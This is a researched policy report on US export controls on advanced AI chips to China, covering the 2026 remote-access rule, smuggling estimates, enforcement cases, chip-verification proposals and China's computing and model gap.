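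An operator also can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as if they were one facility. But the rule doesn't limit how much one customer can rent in total. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated companies, and each company would be below the threshold. Training one large model across ten sites would be slow and awkward, though running a finished model on them would be fairly easy. If the customer connected the sites itself, a regulator might argue that they had become linked, but the operators might never find out.

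#### Existing services and exempt ones

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against those that carry on without one. The wording suggests that BIS is less sure of its power over chips that arrived lawfully than over future shipments. BIS also makes several assertions about whether such arrangements had been legal all along, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

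BIS treats owning chips differently from renting them. If a Chinese company wants to buy a thousand H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS presumes that it will refuse. If the company wants to rent the same number from a Malaysian operator, BIS reviews the application case by case, without a presumption. BIS may still refuse both, and there is no record yet of how it treats rental applications.

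The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS thinks these don't pose the same threat to national security. Garekar says those who might benefit include the local operations of TikTok and of Sea Limited, a Singapore internet company.

This exemption may be hard to police. ByteDance, which created TikTok, also develops large language models, and these can run on the same accelerators as its recommendation systems. An operator who rents chips to such a company for recommendations could forbid other uses by contract, but couldn't easily see what the company was computing.

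### Five more countries

The November rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS believes that these countries pose a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

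Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if BIS gets regular reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) specifies that the reports are monthly. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company still needs a licence to supply its Malaysian data centre with chips for a large Chinese customer.

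BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document. This removed the worldwide licence requirement and restored the earlier one for three groups of countries, which include the Gulf states. The table shows how the tests now apply together to an order of a thousand H200s.

| Destination | Buyer | User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, shipped from the United States | Chinese company | The buyer | Yes; case-by-case if the order meets the January conditions |
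| Malaysia | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | The buyer | Yes; presumption of denial |
| Malaysia | Malaysian company | Malaysian customers | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Malaysia | American company | Malaysian customers | No, but BIS must get reports |
| Malaysia | American company | A Chinese company renting all of them | Yes; case-by-case |
| Germany | German company | German customers | No |
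| Germany | German company | A Chinese company renting all of them | Yes; case-by-case |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi company | Saudi customers | Yes, since 2023 |

A Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers faces stricter rules than an American competitor in the same business park. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment", in which local operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. BIS can defend the distinction, since it has far more power over an American company that breaks the rules. But it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, which governments in the region will notice whether or not BIS intended it.

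BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. By early December 2026, BIS had announced no changes to the new rule, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

### How other governments have responded

None of the four South-East Asian governments has openly defied the rule. Singapore's ministries said within hours that they were studying it and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, took up the same request. The ministries added that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with the country to break other countries' laws.

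Singapore is somewhat irritated despite this politeness. It has its own investigation into whether server buyers made false declarations, and its Home Affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, as Garekar recounts.

Malaysia has more to lose, having drawn nearly $100 billion of investment in its data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, and investors and lenders are reassessing the sector.

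Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centres that serve third parties. As of 18 November, a day before the rule took effect, his ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once the United States had officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

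Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that her government was prepared and would examine data centres more closely, because it did not want the country to become a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports both responses, and adds that the regional head of Digital Realty, a data-centre company, stressed that the rule was still interim.

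The Gulf states were already used to licences and negotiated over them directly with Washington. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati government announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips.

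At roughly 56,000 TPP a chip, each authorisation came to nearly 2 billion TPP, about two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap on ordinary licences for a whole country through 2027. That rule would also have let approved operators exceed the cap, but the Gulf governments got their chips through political agreements, which a country with less money to invest in America would struggle to copy.

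European governments had a simpler complaint, which was that the Diffusion Rule imposed a cap on Poland but not on Germany. The end of the rule mostly resolved it. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. Under the November rule, a European data centre with no American owner now needs a US licence to rent more than 758 H200s to Chinese customers, but it doesn't need one to buy the chips for its own use.

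### Why the rule came in November

The United States announced the rule on 16 November 2026, as President Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the day he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Four days before the announcement, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, but the company denies wrongdoing.

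Officials had been working on a rule for months before the scandal. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) described the plans on 31 August, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the government might share a draft with industry as early as September. When The Information published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the department was close to finishing and under heavy criticism. The scandal more likely determined when the rule came out, and perhaps who got to write it, than whether there would be one.

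The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the National Security Council and the Treasury, and adds that they ordered it. Agencies don't normally disclaim authorship of their own rules, and an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unheard of.

The announcement reflected a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that four agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done it. Trump said one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. He said he had no plans to replace his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who joined him on the trip.

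Beijing's influence on the timing is harder to establish. Talks with China clearly mattered to the H200 decision, since Trump said when he announced it in December 2025 that he had told Xi and Xi had responded well. But if the government had wanted a smooth summit in November 2026, it could have waited a week to issue the rule. Reuters notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before other high-level meetings, so the rule may have been meant as leverage. The scandal may also have made further delay too embarrassing.

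Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang had been a main source of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations had put that argument in question. If she is right, a change of mood in Washington could loosen the restrictions about as quickly as a previous one tightened them. The officials who wanted the January conditions for H200s are still in office, and those conditions remain in force.

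### From chips to models

The November rule also deleted the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the control list, Morrison Foerster notes. This is odd, because five months earlier the government had used export controls against AI models.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement for models, but Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

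The June order extended the controls from hardware to the models developers build with it. It could work because customers use these models over a network while the developer keeps the weights, much as a cloud company keeps the chips it rents out. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its models, which Nvidia can't do with a chip it has sold. The government could not cut off access this way to a model whose weights were already public.

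Companies have much less guidance on export controls for models than for chips. Nvidia can calculate from a specification sheet whether a new accelerator needs a licence for China, and can design one that doesn't. The Diffusion Rule would have given AI developers a comparable threshold of 10^26 operations. With the rule's entry for model weights gone, the control list has no such threshold, and a developer has to ask officials whether they object to a release.

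## How many controlled chips get through, and can anyone check?

Smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China, but the best estimates leave the number uncertain by a factor of five. This is diversion, a failure of enforcement in which a controlled item reaches a user or country that the US government hasn't licensed to have it. Diversion doesn't include renting chips in data centres abroad, which a gap in the law generally allowed Chinese companies to do until November 2026.

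### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers used cases reported in the news to model two routes, one with relatively small purchases and one with large ones. They didn't know how many buyers there were or how much each had bought, so they simulated the totals many times, drawing both numbers from plausible ranges. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called the listing data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

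Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit adjusts for the greater speed of newer chips, but an H200 counts as one because it does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100.

Epoch AI, a research group, made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or missing. The researchers reduced this figure for claims that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of all smuggling had been detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. The second method starts from the grey market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles. The median estimates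 were 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, respectively.

The table also includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk, who projected the CNAS figure into 2025. All the numbers are as Epoch AI reports them, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
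| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The agreement between these estimates is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Zakaria built on the CNAS model and Epoch AI used parts of it to estimate the grey market, so all three may share its mistakes. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases also account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and both were unproven when Epoch AI published.

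The smuggling estimate depends most on the guessed detection rate. Epoch AI's range for that rate includes both 10% and 80%, and for the same set of genuine cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

Epoch AI probably made its estimate look too precise by averaging the two methods, which largely treats their errors as independent. The combined range starts at 290,000, while the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. Since both methods rely heavily on press investigations, 180,000 seems a safer lower bound.

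Even that would be a serious leak. Before the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia legally sold China enough of them to equal about 220,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is three times as large, and would be about a third of China's total computing capacity.

None of these estimates covers 2026. Investigators have since disrupted several large operations, and the United States has relaxed its rules on the H200. Both changes could have reduced smuggling, though Epoch AI makes no forecast.

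### What prosecutors have alleged

The largest American case concerns Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the company, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary that was sending them on. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million of servers in China in the indictment, all from April and May 2025, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total arrived. The value of a case may therefore overstate the value of the chips that reached China.

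The Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Much of that sum must come from the Super Micro case. In a separate case, Singapore's authorities arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

Firmer evidence covers far fewer chips. In another American case, involving a company called Hao Global, the parties to a plea deal accepted that 1,776 H100-class chips were believed to have reached China. Their combined computing power is less than 1% of the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

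### How much did Chinese companies rent?

Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, and there seems to be no comparable public estimate for rented chips. The closest figure is the "billions of dollars' worth" of Nvidia chips in the Reuters story on AsiaOne.

The Super Micro servers allegedly cost $2.5 billion and held about 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly $18,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, roughly $12 billion of rented hardware would match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. That is small compared with the nearly $100 billion invested in Malaysia's data centres since 2021, although much of that investment pays for buildings and power, and many of the customers aren't Chinese.

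Renting could therefore easily have supplied as much capacity as smuggling, though the comparison is too crude to rely on much. Operators know who rented what, and under the remote-access rule of November 2026 the larger ones must tell BIS to get a licence to continue. Officials may soon have a much better figure for renting than for smuggling.

### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's larger customers, shows how long the US government can take to act on a suspicion. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, costing at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

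The Justice and Commerce Departments gave the official timeline in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

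BIS did not restrict Megaspeed for another seventeen months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay and said the Treasury, Defense and State departments supported trade restrictions (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Axios reported that Bessent had also confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay at a White House meeting. The Commerce Department says the confrontation never happened (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

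On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any licence. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not claim to have proved any diversion, and as of 24 November no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported.

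Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and promises to use every legal means to protect its rights.

The delay matters for policy because a committee of several departments decides who goes on the list. If Bessent's account is right, Commerce held up a decision that most of the other departments supported. The joint statement does not mention a criminal investigation as the cause, though one can be a good reason to avoid public action.

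Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing did not affect its sales. But the listing does make it harder for Megaspeed to buy from other suppliers, or to get spare parts and updates for the chips it already has.

### Why BIS struggles to check

BIS's budget is small for the work it has to do. It was $191 million a year when CNAS published its report, with about $55 million going to enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three cases. The administration asked for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year and $450 million for 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think that even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, and they also see its outdated technology as a problem.

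Besides its funding problems, BIS can lose track of a chip after its first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and many through server builders and distributors, who sell to a large network of smaller resellers around the world. An American supplier isn't liable for what a reseller does later unless it knew what the reseller was planning, though the law defines knowledge broadly. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but American investigators usually need another government's help to see the reseller's records or enter its premises.

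BIS also lacks a good list of which chips should be where. Its licence applications and export filings show what exporters shipped, but not what is in a particular building today. Most owners don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS, though approved data-centre operators must keep them and report twice a year.

### Checking paperwork and buildings

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that officials or companies could introduce within about a year. The cheapest is to follow the paperwork for a sample of chips from the factory to the final buyer. Companies and auditors could start now, and software could read most of the documents. But smugglers can forge documents, so the researchers rate the method's effectiveness as low and expect it to catch only less sophisticated offenders.

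Visiting the data centre is far more effective and far more expensive. It helps that an inspector doesn't have to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the owner's list has gone, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

In the Megaspeed reports, about 37% of the chips were unaccounted for. An inspector with a complete list who asked to see ten chips at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 5% were missing, the inspector would need to ask for 59 chips to have a 95% chance. Getting the list and access to the building is harder than checking this many chips.

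Inspectors must also check that the chips they see are real and working. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged an inspection to hide that the servers were gone. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test machines and verify the identity of the people who show them round. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, especially with AI-generated video.

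A more unusual proposal is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips, within a day or two, to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would confirm the chips' identity and return them. This wouldn't disturb a data centre much. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year, or roughly five chips, because of faults. No government has tried the idea for export controls, and it would need a register of chips and trained staff at each post. It may also work less well for Nvidia's newest products, which come as tightly integrated racks.

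### Measuring distance with a signal

Officials could also check a chip's location remotely, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip whose owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, and the reply arrives 5 milliseconds later. The chip can be at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 kilometres from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would rise only to 750 kilometres.

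A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it could be in either Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Ordinary network congestion can cause a delay like that even when the chip is nearby. The method therefore needs servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia describes its software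 as opt-in, which limits its use for enforcement because smugglers can choose not to use it.

The checks also can't begin until a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they don't cover shipping and storage. A well-resourced adversary could interfere with the timing or compromise a server. A missing answer doesn't prove smuggling, but with a register of chips, BIS would at least know which owner to question.

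Location checks do nothing about renting. A chip in Kuala Lumpur will correctly answer from Kuala Lumpur even if every customer is in Beijing.

### Building controls into the chip

More ambitious proposals would have the chip itself record or limit how much computation it performs. Ansari describes one design that scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which needs a valid licence to keep its part of the chip working. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate guard processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

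The H100 already has counters that record its operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest option. But engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a determined adversary.

None of these features is ready. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop them, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. If the firms began now, that would happen some time between 2032 and 2034. Chips that smugglers have already moved would still lack the features.

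Nvidia and the Chinese government have both objected to anything resembling a back door. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in off switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

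This is a strong objection to an off switch, because anyone who stole the controlling keys could disable a hospital's or a bank's computers along with a smuggler's. It is much weaker against a location check, which only needs the chip to prove its identity and answer promptly. But customers may not trust the distinction. Beijing's distrust hardly matters for chips that the controls are meant to keep out of China, but a distrustful Malaysian or Saudi buyer could eventually choose a supplier that doesn't include the feature.

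### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's engineers may be less worried. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the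 interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but the working prototype for the H100 supports him.

The Chip Security Act became much more likely to pass in December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the act. Both chambers still had to hold their final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

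The act's effect would depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. The committee's text allows location signals, but it also allows periodic audits, and a company's own attestation could be enough. If the department chose attestations, it could comply with the act and still learn very little about where the chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits aren't necessarily random, so an owner might have time to prepare for a visit. The requirement would also cover only chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, which could be as late as December 2027.

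## How much have the controls held back China's computing power and AI?

The controls can look like a success or a disappointment, depending on the measure. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese firms can use perhaps a seventh as much computing power as the United States has. Yet their best models trail American ones by only six to nine months.

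The figures differ so much because Chinese firms can compensate for chip shortages. A company that can't get enough domestic chips can import, smuggle or rent foreign ones, and a developer short of chips can still use better algorithms or learn from American models.

### What Chinese factories make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million:

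880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share reaches only 6%. The estimate is in line with the 5.3% for 2025 and 2.2% for 2027 that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite for Huawei and other Chinese firms together. The share is falling because Nvidia is growing faster than Huawei, which made about 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will nearly double its output this year.

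Memory is the main limit for now. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production roughly as follows:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, simpler memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100 and a 910C about three-quarters, so the chips with foreign memory supply roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing power this year. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Without any foreign memory, Huawei would be making about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

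Epoch AI's own projection for later years is bleaker. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The projection may be too pessimistic because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which are half of Huawei's units today. Huawei's published plans don't include more such chips, but it could change them if HBM runs short.

The projection is more useful for showing how the bottleneck moves. Nvidia's advantage is the product of how much more usable HBM it has and how much more computation it gets from each gigabyte:

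2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Even if China's memory makers made up most of the shortfall in supply, Huawei could still be far behind Nvidia, because the gap between their processors would be widening. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

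Huawei has also had to build its AI chips from smaller pieces of silicon. The 910C joined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950, which depends more on SMIC, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. At SMIC's estimated 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the smaller size would raise the chance that a piece has no defects from 39% to 57%.

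Including other Chinese chip designers doesn't change the overall conclusion much. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. On those assumptions, Huawei's domestic rivals together would have a bit less than a third as much Chinese HBM as Huawei in 2026, and a bit less than half as much in 2028.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that weak chips needn't hold China back. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him asking why Chinese firms can't simply use four or ten times as many, since AI is a parallel computing problem. Huawei does something like this, linking 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and it plans to link 8,192. But traffic between distant chips in the larger system shares links that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this matters.

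Huang's argument also works only if the extra chips exist. One favoured company could perhaps get ten times as many, but the whole country can't when its largest designer makes a quarter as many as Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply.

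### What Chinese firms can use

ChinaTalk's researchers estimated China's total AI compute from both supply and demand, at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centers worldwide that were working or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together these sites come to about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That would put the world total at about 44 million and China's share at about 6%.

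Estimates of the American lead are harder to reconcile. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's. Multiplying ChinaTalk's figure for China by seven would put US capacity at 18 to 20 million, which would leave about half of the world's computing power outside both countries. That is hard to believe, because American sites dominate the list of the largest. A likely explanation is that Wang's ratio counts chips that Chinese firms rent abroad as part of China's capacity. The research firm Rhodium Group counts them this way and gets a similar ratio. The gap in chips on Chinese soil is therefore probably wider than seven to one.

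Chinese companies also have less money, so export controls aren't the only reason for the gap. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, which is more than four times as much per year. The controls may have caused some of this difference, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less to spend money on.

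#### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to be removed, so they counted and measured the cooling units on each building to estimate its power capacity. They then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale about four months before each building opened, and how many of them that much power could run.

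They estimated that the Horinger site had 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.475 million H100 equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

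Horinger also needs about 2.1 kilowatts of electrical power for computing per H100 equivalent, three times what an H100-class chip draws by itself. Servers and networking account for part of the difference. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate this inefficiency better than most countries.

The comparison exaggerates the national gap, because China spreads its chips over more small sites. Spreading them out hardly matters for serving customers, since a finished model can run in many places at once, but it matters more for training, where a developer wants as many chips as possible exchanging results quickly.

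### How far behind Chinese models are

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, as measured by its index of benchmarks. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months. There is little to measure before 2023, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

China's lag behind American AI shrank considerably in the first two years of the controls. Chinese labs took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American capabilities that year.

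If China ever did catch up with the United States, it has since fallen behind again. Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lag of up to nine months. Both figures are judgements rather than new measurements, and they are close to the earlier average. The safest reading is that the lag narrowed until early 2025, then stopped narrowing and may have grown.

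This is a short lag for a country with so few chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. A sevenfold shortage equals about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7), so Chinese models would be 17 to 28 months behind if their quality depended only on the country's total computing power. A lag of six to nine months would correspond to a shortage of between 1.5-fold and 2.8-fold.

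National totals of computing power are a rough guide to how much the controls have held back China's AI, because a Chinese lab can devote a larger share of its chips to one training run, while American labs also need chips to serve hundreds of millions of users. Labs that are behind also waste less computing power on failed experiments, since they know which approach worked for the leaders.

RAND argued that comparing individual models misses the larger American advantage, which is its greater supply of chips for using AI throughout the economy. A Chinese company may have a model as good as America's from last spring and still be unable to run many copies of it. If this is right, the controls' effect would be least visible in benchmarks.

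### DeepSeek's chips

Both sides of the debate cite DeepSeek, which trained R1 and its base model, V3, on H800s. The 2022 rule had left the H800 as fast at AI arithmetic as the H100, so R1's success is good evidence that the rule was badly drawn. Opponents of the controls concluded from R1 that clever engineers could work around them, but it is much weaker evidence about the stricter rules that replaced the 2022 one.

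DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to make American policy look effective, so his statement deserves some weight.

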